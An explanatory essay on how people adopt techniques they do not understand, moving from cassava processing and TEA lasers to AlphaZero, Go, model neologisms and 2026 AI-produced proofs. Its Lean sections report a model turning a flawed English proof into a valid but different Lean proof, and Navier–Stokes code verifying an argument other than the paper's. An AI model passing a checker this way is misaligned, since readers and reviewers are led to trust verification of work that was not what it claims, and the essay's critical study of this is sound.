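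The farmers knew the procedure but had no vivid sense of what it prevented. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that copying a technique without its rationale works as long as the situation stays the same, but that people often need to know why it works before they can adapt it to new conditions. Hunger might have driven the farmers to eat the roots even if they had understood the danger. But someone who knows that the three days remove the poison can judge the risk of skipping them or look for another way to remove it.

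In one of Henrich's examples, understanding a technique might have led people to abandon it. Naskapi hunters in Labrador, Canada, heated a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Henrich suggests that the cracks were more or less random, and so kept the hunters from returning too often to places that the caribou had learned to avoid. Hunters who knew this would probably have dropped the ritual and followed their hunches. The excerpt includes no comparison of hunting success with and without the bones, so this is a conjecture and much weaker evidence than the cassava case.

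### What bow-makers know

Asking experts how their own tools work is a more direct test of understanding than guessing what a cook might infer. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood did this with the Hadza, who live in northern Tanzania and get most of their meat by hunting with bows. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) reports that Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. The bow-makers predicted how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise of the shot, and the researchers compared their answers with experiments and engineering research.

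One question was whether a bow that takes more strength to pull makes the arrow faster, slower or neither. Another was how a greater distance between the string and the inside of the bow affects the arrow's speed. An archer can feel the first change in his arms, while the second works less obviously, by shortening the stretch over which the string pushes the arrow.

The bow makers understood some of these trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom instead of performance. Older makers did not reliably know more than younger ones. The researchers also found no small group of experts whose knowledge stood out, which rules out the explanation that a few people understand bows and everyone else copies them.

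This supports Derex's finding outside the laboratory, among people who depend on the technology and have used it since childhood, though Boyd worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. But the makers knew a good deal, so the evidence supports a weaker claim than "no understanding". Harris says the cultural and cognitive explanations could both be right. Interviews also capture only what people can put into words, and a maker who gives the wrong answer about string distance may still correct a bad bow by feel. And what today's makers know doesn't establish what the people who first improved the bow knew.

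Archaeologists face the same uncertainty when they interpret old tools. After a paper on early arrow poison from southern Africa appeared in January 2026, Anders Högberg, who led the Gothenburg experiment, was quoted in The Past's *Technological evolution* as saying that using bows and poison requires an understanding of cause and effect. Hunters can see that a poisoned animal dies. It is harder to tell from the arrows how much else they understood, since the Tukanoans use a complicated chemical process every day without knowing any chemistry.

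### Lasers that worked only after a visit

Trained physicists also copy techniques they don't understand. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins (1974) followed the spread of a new laser from Canada to Britain. He located seven British laboratories that had built or were building one in 1971, and later interviewed people at five North American laboratories that had passed on the technique.

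Physicists wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but at high pressure the electric current tends to jump through the gas as an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem by sending the current across the laser beam instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form. This design is called the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser. Someone who had built the simple version could make another in a few days.

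Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone from one. Even then, the first attempts often failed, and the builders had to go back with more questions. One group made what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but couldn't get it to run and gave up.

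Some of this was ordinary secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that scientists publish enough to show they have done something, but never enough for others to do it. Another scientist said he always told visitors the truth, but not the whole truth. The failure of the written instructions therefore doesn't show whether scientists withheld the missing knowledge or couldn't express it.

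The better evidence is that the successful laboratories did not know what made their own lasers work. One builder had four contradictory theories. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins describes a detail that nobody thought to mention. The wire between a large capacitor and the laser's top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance, a property that resists sudden changes in current. A physicist working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, making the wire too long. A visitor who had seen a working laser would copy the awkward metal frame that held the capacitor near the electrode, and the laser would fire even if neither the visitor nor the host knew what the frame was for.

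The builders could also be wrong about what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes required very precise machining, which another laboratory found impossible. But a British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape with templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well.

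What the visitors picked up is called tacit knowledge, meaning abilities that people pass on through contact but that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. Collins claims that all knowledge depends partly on tacit rules, even algebra, where a student has to know what counts as the same *x*. The laser examples support a weaker claim. Once physicists knew that inductance mattered, they could put the length of the wire in the instructions. A later article about the laser even included scale drawings and part numbers, but one laboratory that used it still began by telephoning the authors.

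Recovering the missing detail can take a long time. Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly its vibrations die away, and others managed to repeat the measurements only about twenty years later. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) stresses personal contact and trust, but he also thinks that adding a little more information to experimental reports would help.

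### What the third premise can still claim

Cassava processing and the early TEA lasers are hard to reconcile with the claim that knowledge must lie in concepts people can acquire if it is to survive. People learned what to do, but the concepts that explain why it works came later or from somebody else. People were relying on techniques without anyone knowing why they worked long before computers could check proofs that no mathematician can explain.

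The premise holds in a weaker form, because the bottleneck keeps techniques copyable even if nobody understands them. An inherited technique has to consist of things that people can notice, remember and do, either with their hands or with tools that they can also make and use. A mother could show her daughter how to grate a root and wait two days, but not how to adjust a million numbers in the right order.

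Because a technique can be copied, later generations can also study it. Dufour could measure the cyanide after each stage because Tukanoan women still carried out the stages one at a time and in the same order. A researcher can leave out a step, lengthen a wire or move a weight and see what changes. Working out a technique is less reliable when only the finished object remains. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* points out that someone who finds a discarded tool may work out how to make it, but that this is less plausible the more opaque its construction is.

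The explanation for a technique may come long after people start using it. People in the Americas ate bitter cassava safely for thousands of years before anyone could explain the chemistry. During that time, their knowledge was human in the sense that any of them could learn to use it, which was enough to get most of the technique's benefits.

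## Machine strategies that people learned

People developed cassava processing, the Hadza bow and the TEA laser. When a machine finds a strategy, someone has to learn it from the machine before people can pass it on to each other. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether such a strategy can survive among people after the machine is gone. The strategy lasted until the end of the experiment in nine of the 15 groups that started with machines.

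### Losing points first

Participants had ten moves to collect points in a network of 12 nodes joined by 30 links. Each link they took earned them 0, 100, 200 or 400 points, or lost them 50. They could see the links out of a node only once they reached it, so they couldn't plan a route in advance.

The nodes belonged to four levels, which players couldn't see. Links between nodes on the lowest level gave up to 200 points, while the links worth 400 started only from the highest level. To get from the lowest level to the highest, a player had to take at least three links that each lost them 50 points. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points, while one who accepted three losses at the start could earn up to 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650.

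The 1,155 participants formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half were entirely human. In the other half, a machine took three of the eight places in the first generation, and people took all the other places. The machine was a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Like the people, it saw only the next links, and it did no planning. It played 20,000 practice rounds in about five minutes, while people in the first generation had time for six rounds. Early in training, it also settled for the immediate rewards, and it found the better strategy only later.

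From the second generation on, participants saw the average scores of five randomly chosen players from the previous generation and picked one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. They watched their chosen player's moves on four networks, repeated them, and then tried each network alone. Finally they solved four new networks, and the next generation learned from recordings of those moves. Players could not pass on explanations, and memorising a route did not help because nobody played the same network twice.

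In the human-only populations, one of the 600 participants discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. None of the 195 people in the first generation of either kind of population found it. In nine mixed populations, people used the strategy in every later generation. In the other six, at least one person learned it from a machine, but it disappeared before the end.

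People in the second generation of the mixed populations earned about 405 points more per network than their counterparts in the human-only populations. By the fifth generation, the advantage had fallen to about 229 points. Chance may explain some of this decline because the margins of error are wide, but the six populations that lost the strategy would also have lowered the average.

At the start, 55 of the 56 possible sets of five players a learner could see included a machine, and 90% of learners chose a machine as their teacher. By the last generation, everyone's chain of teachers led back to a machine, even in populations that had lost the machine's strategy. If only one person was still using the strategy, each learner had a five-in-eight chance of seeing that person's score. A learner who saw it still had to work out from a few demonstrations that the losses were deliberate.

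Participants also wrote down how they approached the task, although they knew that nobody would pass these descriptions on. In each later generation of the mixed populations, about 30% to 50% of people described accepting losses on purpose. Almost nobody in the human-only populations did, except in the one population that had found the strategy.

This is a better result for understanding than that of Derex's wheel experiment, perhaps because players can more easily see why the strategy works. A player who takes three losses finds the 400-point links within the same ten moves, whereas it is hard to tell from a faster wheel why it is faster. But the people who coded the descriptions recorded only whether each one mentioned the strategy, so they could have counted a player who noticed that losses led to better links the same as one who simply followed the rule "take the losses first".

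The strategy was also less foreign to human thinking than one might guess from the figure of one in 600. The researchers knew it in advance, because they had designed the networks to reward it and had discarded the roughly 9% in which chasing immediate rewards did better. Anyone who has saved money or studied for an exam has given something up now for a larger benefit later. The participants needed a reason to try a familiar idea more than they needed a new one, and they had a few minutes and an average bonus of 70 pence. Brinkmann and colleagues say that people could have discovered the strategy, but that limited time and attention made this very rare.

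### When a machine's strategy can spread

Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to change how people solve problems. It must be hard for people to discover, or they will find it without the machine. People must be able to learn it and pass it on. And it must have an advantage that they can recognise, so that they know whom to copy. In the earlier experiment by Thompson and colleagues, visible scores helped people keep a difficult sorting method.

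A computer simulation varied the first two conditions more widely than was possible with human participants. The simulated players could use a random strategy, which earned about 600 points on average, a short-sighted one, which earned about 1,400, or the best one, which earned about 2,200. The simulated machines discovered strategies at 1,000 times the human rate. Having machines in the first generation raised later human earnings only if people rarely found the best strategy, machines found it easily, and passing it on was moderately difficult.

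The machines made this difference only when learners copied the highest scorer they could see. This may be because one good player can then teach several others, which makes up for failed attempts at copying. Three of the eight players in the first generation are machines, so if learners choose teachers at random, about 37.5% of them will choose one that has the best strategy. If each attempt to copy it succeeds 90% of the time and nobody rediscovers it, the share of players with the strategy falls from 37.5% to about 25% after four generations.

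### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess is a harder test, because people had studied the game for centuries before computers played it. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside the program for ideas that the best human players might not have, then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters.

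AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers took positions where a stronger and a weaker version of the program disagreed about the best move. They reasoned that these positions would involve ideas the program had learned late in training. In each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones its search had rejected.

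They assumed that some concept, such as gaining space, explained the preference, and that it corresponded to a direction in the network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. Write z⁺ₜ for the activations t moves into the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ for those at the same point in a rejected one. The method looks for a list of numbers v such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

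The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. The preferred continuation must score at least as high at every step. If the concept is something to avoid, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Among all the lists that fit, the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring signs. This tends to set most entries to zero and so leaves out irrelevant information. (Taken literally, a list of zeros would satisfy the condition, so the calculation also needs a minimum gap between the scores.)

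Many of the candidate concepts were of little use because they described familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another neural network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it to imitate the final version's choices in some of these positions, then tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

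Schut and colleagues used a second filter to test for novelty. They recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games between strong human players. They broke each set of activations down into basic patterns and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reconstructed it more accurately than the human patterns did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

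The four students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's moves in the same puzzles, along with some of the continuations it had calculated, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

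| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though one solved only one more puzzle than before. No control group of grandmasters tried the second set without the lesson, so the second set may have been easier. The players could also have learned something more general than the concepts, such as that the natural-looking move was often wrong. But the scores may understate what they learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the new puzzles and then chose a different one.

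The grandmasters' comments are better evidence of understanding than the scores. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn into attacking it, then retreated to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences, which later allowed White to sacrifice the queen. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster explained why provoking the pawn was clever and how White could use it to open lines of attack. This player solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of the four new ones afterwards.

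The teaching didn't always work. Another concept was to play for space and active pieces despite having lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this concept before the lesson, but rejected its move in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player probably hadn't learned the concept, and suggest that more examples might have helped.

The grandmaster who praised the bishop move could explain it in ordinary chess vocabulary. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it applies ideas and how it combines them. Human players learn rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, that affect which moves they consider. AlphaZero never learned those rules, so it starts with different assumptions about which moves are worth considering. A grandmaster who already knows the component ideas can learn a new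 way of using them from a few examples, but a beginner probably couldn't.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players had no experimenter to select concepts for them. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs became available in 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines whether human play changed, using more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021.

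They analyzed only the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate how much each human move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. A move that reduced it by two percentage points, for example, would score 98 out of 100. The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared.

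Players also became more inventive. Shin and colleagues looked for the move at which each game first differed from every earlier game in the database. That move should come later as more games are recorded, and for decades it generally did. After superhuman AI arrived, it began to come earlier.

The new moves also improved. Before superhuman AI, the move that took a game into new territory was about 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.09 points, because new moves had improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60.

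Players might have been memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for changes that memorisation would not explain. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% also improved after 2016. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99% of games had already departed from every earlier game by move 21. Players also replied better when their opponents strayed from the program's preferred moves. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the database, as if they had been played before AlphaGo's victory. This should have stopped memorised AI moves from counting as new, but the rise in novelty barely changed.

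The evidence that AI caused the improvement is mainly the timing, because there is no comparison group of professionals who never encountered the programs. KataGo's ratings are also not completely neutral. Players who train with similar programs may learn to favor the same moves, and KataGo may then rate those moves more highly than they deserve in a game between two people. Even so, such a sharp change after 66 fairly flat years is hard to explain as coincidence.

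The players could apply what they had learned to new positions, but a record of moves can't show whether they could also explain it. AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th in its second game against Lee, surprised the experts watching. Professionals have improved a great deal since that game, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) write in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people have yet to understand the general concept behind the move.

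### Discoveries that stay with the machine

These cases are a biased sample because they include only discoveries that people could learn. Brinkmann and colleagues adjusted their task after pilot experiments in which people found the best strategy without help when it was simple, but couldn't learn it and pass it on when it required a long and exact sequence of moves. The final version falls between the two. The experiment shows that machine discoveries can enter human culture, but it can't show how often they do.

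Schut and colleagues selected their concepts even more deliberately. Their teachability filter rejected 97.6% of the candidates, but many of those were probably familiar or useless, and the student was a neural network, so the figure doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people. But the four grandmasters tried only concepts that had passed, and they still missed more than half of the final puzzles. AlphaZero may owe much of its strength to knowledge that doesn't take the form of separate, teachable concepts, or to the amount of calculation it does, and the study was not designed to measure either.

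Brinkmann and colleagues classify discoveries by how hard they are for people to make and how hard they are to pass on. Human culture consists of discoveries that people can manage to both make and pass on. Machines could add discoveries that people would almost never make but could still teach each other, such as the strategy of accepting early losses in the reward networks. Machines could also make discoveries that people can't learn or preserve, and anyone who wanted the benefits of those would have to rely on the machine.

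Their example of such a discovery is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They argue that it predicts these shapes at a superhuman level but has not yet given people new intuitions about the problem, as AlphaGo and AlphaZero did for board games. People have not understood how AlphaFold makes its predictions, but a biologist can still use a predicted shape and check it against laboratory measurements without being able to predict the next one unaided.

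AlphaFold fits the argument that a discovery doesn't need a human learner if it is stored in weights that can be copied. But Brinkmann and colleagues give it only as an example and didn't test whether anyone could learn from it. People may also leave some machine discoveries unlearned because they have little need to learn them, not just because the discoveries are difficult. Go professionals have to play without a computer, so they have a strong reason to learn the programs' strategies, while a biologist can run AlphaFold again for each new protein.

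What people can learn from machines may also change. Brinkmann and colleagues expect larger populations to preserve harder strategies, because somebody is more likely to master them. Teaching and clearer explanations from AI systems, neither of which their participants had, could also help. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), which announced the study's publication in *Nature Communications* that August, Eisenmann is optimistic that machine discoveries could help people develop new skills instead of making them more dependent, provided the discoveries are comprehensible. The experiment doesn't show how many machine discoveries people will be able to understand.

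### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, without names for what AlphaZero was doing. Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for machine concepts, so that people can talk about them and combine them with concepts they already have. Familiar words can be misleading. If researchers find part of a network that responds to positive and negative language and call it "sentiment", they may assume it matches the human concept. A new word would remind them that it probably doesn't.

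A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word to the model's vocabulary and train only that word's embedding. Each training example pairs a request containing the new word with a better and a worse response, and training adjusts the embedding until the model favours the better one. The new word can then be used in ordinary sentences, and the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

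Researchers trained Google's Gemma model to understand new words, mostly for human concepts. When asked to guess a number from one to nine, Gemma nearly always chose five or seven. Even with a hundred guesses, it had only about a 20% chance of hitting a number picked at random. A new word trained to mean "give a different answer" made its guesses much more varied.

Another trial went in the opposite direction, from the model to people. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained a new word to capture the difference between its highest- and lowest-rated answers. When they used the word to ask for an extremely good tiramisu recipe, the answer was effusive and richly worded. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good in this sense, Gemma refused to give a recipe, and refusals were often its lowest-rated answers.

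This gave the researchers some insight into what Gemma rates highly, but the demonstration is modest. Gemma gave the two kinds of answer average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of five. The researchers could also describe their findings in ordinary English, so the trial doesn't show that a new word can convey a concept people lack.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if existing language can describe anything at sufficient length, because it would be awkward to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". Chess players have "fork" and "pin" for the same reason. Short words are also easy to combine, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Hewitt and colleagues expect machines that surpass people to use some concepts that people lack, so they disagree with the objection that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway.

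A name makes an idea easier to pass on only between people who already know what the name means. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that referring to a concept is not the same as understanding it, and they argue that a successful new word must name something the learner can grasp. This was one reason researchers chose chess champions as AlphaZero's students.

Asking the model what a new word means doesn't necessarily help people understand it. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes an informal trial in which researchers trained a word that made a small Gemma model answer in a single sentence. When they asked the model for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack". The paper uses the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that have a real connection for the model but seem unintuitive to people. Anyone can use the trained word to get a short answer,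 but explaining why the model connects it with "lack" is much harder.

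## AI proofs that mathematicians struggled to read

AlphaZero showed the grandmasters good moves without reasons for them. A proof consists of reasons, so a machine that proves theorems should be easier to learn from than one that plays chess. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs of several famous open problems. Five mathematicians turned one proof into a short, readable argument the day OpenAI announced it. With others, mathematicians came to believe the result but learned very little from the proof.

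### How a proof became common knowledge

In 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a proof when it survives a social process in which others read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it in their own work. They opposed a plan to prove mechanically that computer programs work, because such proofs would be too long and tedious for anyone to read and so would never go through that process. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that the three denied that mechanical checking is what makes mathematics trustworthy, but didn't claim that such checking fails.

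In an essay that first appeared on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede cite the mathematician William Thurston's 1994 writing for the view that mathematicians also want understanding from a proof. They want to know what makes a theorem true, in ideas they can grasp, explain to other experts and use again. But understanding alone isn't enough. In 1993, two critics used one of Thurston's own theorems as an example of a great insight with incomplete proofs, which they said could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration" for everyone else.

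Until recently, a correct proof was usually also intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede explain that to write an enormously complicated proof, a person first had to grasp some of the ideas that made the theorem true, and other people could learn those ideas. Unlike the argument about teaching, this explanation depends on how people find proofs, not on how they pass them on.

Human mathematicians have also produced work that failed to spread. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c when a + b = c. Cohn hasn't studied the proof and assumes for the sake of argument that it is valid. Even so, other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand the papers, Mochizuki has not managed to explain them well enough to change that, and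 the work has had much less impact than one would hope.

If the proof is wrong, though, the social process worked, because it kept a bad argument out of mathematics. Outsiders have had trouble telling whether the proof is right, because people could check it only by understanding it. With formal verification, a computer can check a formalized proof whether or not people understand it.

### A proof that people digested in a day

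On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. Mathematicians expected the arrangements with the most such pairs to be more or less rescaled grids, for which the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements that beat this by a factor that grows as a power of n.

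The same day, as Kallel and El Louadi recount, Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin posted what they called a "short, digested, human-verified version" of the argument. They traced its crucial ideas to earlier work by human mathematicians, and Sawin later worked out an explicit value for one of its constants. OpenAI wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, that the result had already inspired further developments.

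Tao calls this kind of work proof digestion, in which people rework a correct proof until they understand it and can use its ideas. People digested the May proof quickly. They could explain why the result held, connect it to what they already knew and improve on it, so the proof counts as understood, not just checkable.

### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Someone writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before it. An author can mark a gap with the keyword "sorry", but anyone can search the code for such gaps and for extra assumptions. If there are none, the proof is complete, even if no human has read it.

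The kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the statement in the code. People still have to judge whether that statement means what the original question meant. In the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal balls, the mathematician Thomas Hales and his team established that the density of a packing inside a sphere of radius r is at most

π/√18 + c/r,

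where π/√18 is about 74%. A critic later noticed that in this statement the number c could be different for each packing, while the intended statement needed a single c for all of them. Kallel and El Louadi stress that the project was neither rushed nor careless. Every step was valid, so the kernel had nothing to object to.

Definitions can cause the same trouble. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) gives the example of Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which says that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, equals 2. It holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2). Hollowing a smaller cube out of the middle doubles all three numbers, so the answer becomes 4. Euler assumed that his solids had no holes or cavities, and mathematicians took another hundred years to write a definition that excluded them. A machine given a definition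 that allows them could produce a correct proof about the wrong kind of solid.

On 1 August, OpenAI published proofs of ten more results, each with Lean code and no gaps. Kallel and El Louadi, a consultant and a management-school academic, measured the files. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes, but the statements that a person would have to read took up only 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. But the statements relied on 218 specially written definitions instead of ones from the shared library that many mathematicians had already examined. The project's own records listed the work as "agent-reviewed", meaning that another AI had reviewed it.

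One of the ten results, a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, was disputed within a day. The conjecture is that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. According to a critique posted online, the new groups failed one of the conjecture's conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and others noticed that it seemed to contain an error of its own and to be machine-written. Four weeks later the dispute was still unresolved, and some participants had settled it for themselves by asking language models who was right.

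Kallel and El Louadi think the May result fared better because five experts had worked through it, while nobody had recruited experts for the August one. That may be part of the reason, but the comparison isn't a fair test because anyone can understand what it means for two points to be one unit apart, while very few people can judge whether a few hundred lines of code capture what Connes meant.

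They also argue that no machine could ever take over this judgement. To check mechanically that a formal statement matches an informal question, a program would need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to judge whether that version was faithful. The argument shows that no formal proof can settle the matter, so people who left it to an AI system would be relying on a judgement instead of a proof. It doesn't show that the AI system would judge it worse than a human expert.

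The checker can also fail. DeMillo and Lipton describe a "summer of Lean soundness bugs" in 2026, when flaws in the software caused it to accept invalid proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. An independent checker missed the errors too. A Lean certificate is therefore not infallible, but programmers can fix a bug and recheck every old proof far faster than people could referee them again.

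### Navier–Stokes

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, so that its speed grows without limit in a finite time, even though viscosity tends to smooth it out.

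OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that a fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time, even if the fluid starts at rest, the force pushing it is smooth, and its energy stays finite. The flow forms a vortex that spirals inward, becoming long and thin as it shrinks and speeds up. The hard part is making the terms in the equations grow enormous while almost cancelling each other, so that the outside force stays finite.

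A group of about 10,000 agents running at once found the proof in 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages. OpenAI's researchers had encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and used the company's Codex software to gather the best insights and pass them on. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. OpenAI finished on 6 September and published two days later.

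Most mathematicians accepted the result, though few could follow the 166-page paper. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes James Maynard of the University of Oxford, who said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was "not written for humans". It didn't mark which parts were important or routine, or show how an idea in one place was used in another. But the Lean code ran as expected, so he thought there was a consensus that the proof was correct.

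This is hard to reconcile with the 1979 argument of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who expected that people would not come to trust a long mechanical proof that nobody had read. Mathematicians largely believed this one within two weeks. Their trust was still partly social, because they had to accept Lean and the formal statement of the problem, but they no longer had to wait for someone to understand the proof before believing it.

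Haste may explain some of the trouble. OpenAI started work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved two Millennium problems. The two were working on related equations with the help of AI. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI, or its agents, knew more about their approach than the company has admitted, but OpenAI denies using their work. He said OpenAI's announcement forced him to rush out his own results, which he also considers badly written, though he thinks the introduction contains the key ideas. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), more than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement complaining that OpenAI had left no time for proper writing or for citing earlier work.

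Readers also had nobody to ask. The physicists who got their lasers working had telephoned or visited someone who already had one. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper lists OpenAI as its author and describes the work as a collaboration between mathematicians and AI models. Outsiders still had no access to the model.

### When the code and the paper differ

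On 6 October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that Lean had in places checked a different argument from the one written in the 166 pages. A reader who worked through all of them would naturally assume that Lean had checked what they read.

They begin with a school-level example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The researchers wrote a false proof of this true statement, claiming that the polynomial equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. They gave the false proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to put the argument into Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof, but it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so it did not verify the original argument.

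This happens because of how people usually ask an AI to translate a proof. The model starts with a formal statement of the theorem and a proof in English, then writes a Lean proof and revises it until the kernel accepts it. No step checks whether the Lean proof follows the English one. If the English proof contains a mistake, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues describe two such departures in the Navier–Stokes proof. One occurs where the Navier–Stokes paper solves an equation for a function on a two-dimensional surface and limits how wildly the solution can vary. To control the solution's first m derivatives, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the function it started from, while the Lean code uses m + 5. The paper sums an infinite series whose terms shrink like the cube of the frequency, while the terms in the code's series shrink like the fourth power.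 Both sums are finite, but the Lean result is weaker than the paper's.

This difference looks harmless for the theorem, since the function is smooth and so has as many derivatives as needed. The paper and the Lean code differ more in the other example. To show that two solutions must be the same, the paper limits the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region. It does this using the size of the difference between the two flows, while the Lean code also uses how steeply that difference changes from place to place. The code splits the expression differently and relies on simpler facts about the operations involved. Neither estimate can easily replace the other.

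Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution of the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true. But anyone who wants to understand it has a problem, because the argument they might learn from is in the paper, and the computer checked the one in the code.

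The paper also contains a theoretical result that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. The result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't show that a careful person or AI would find a particular paper especially hard to translate.

### 722 manuscripts at once

OpenAI published a much larger collection on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and kept the results it judged significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. On average, a result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

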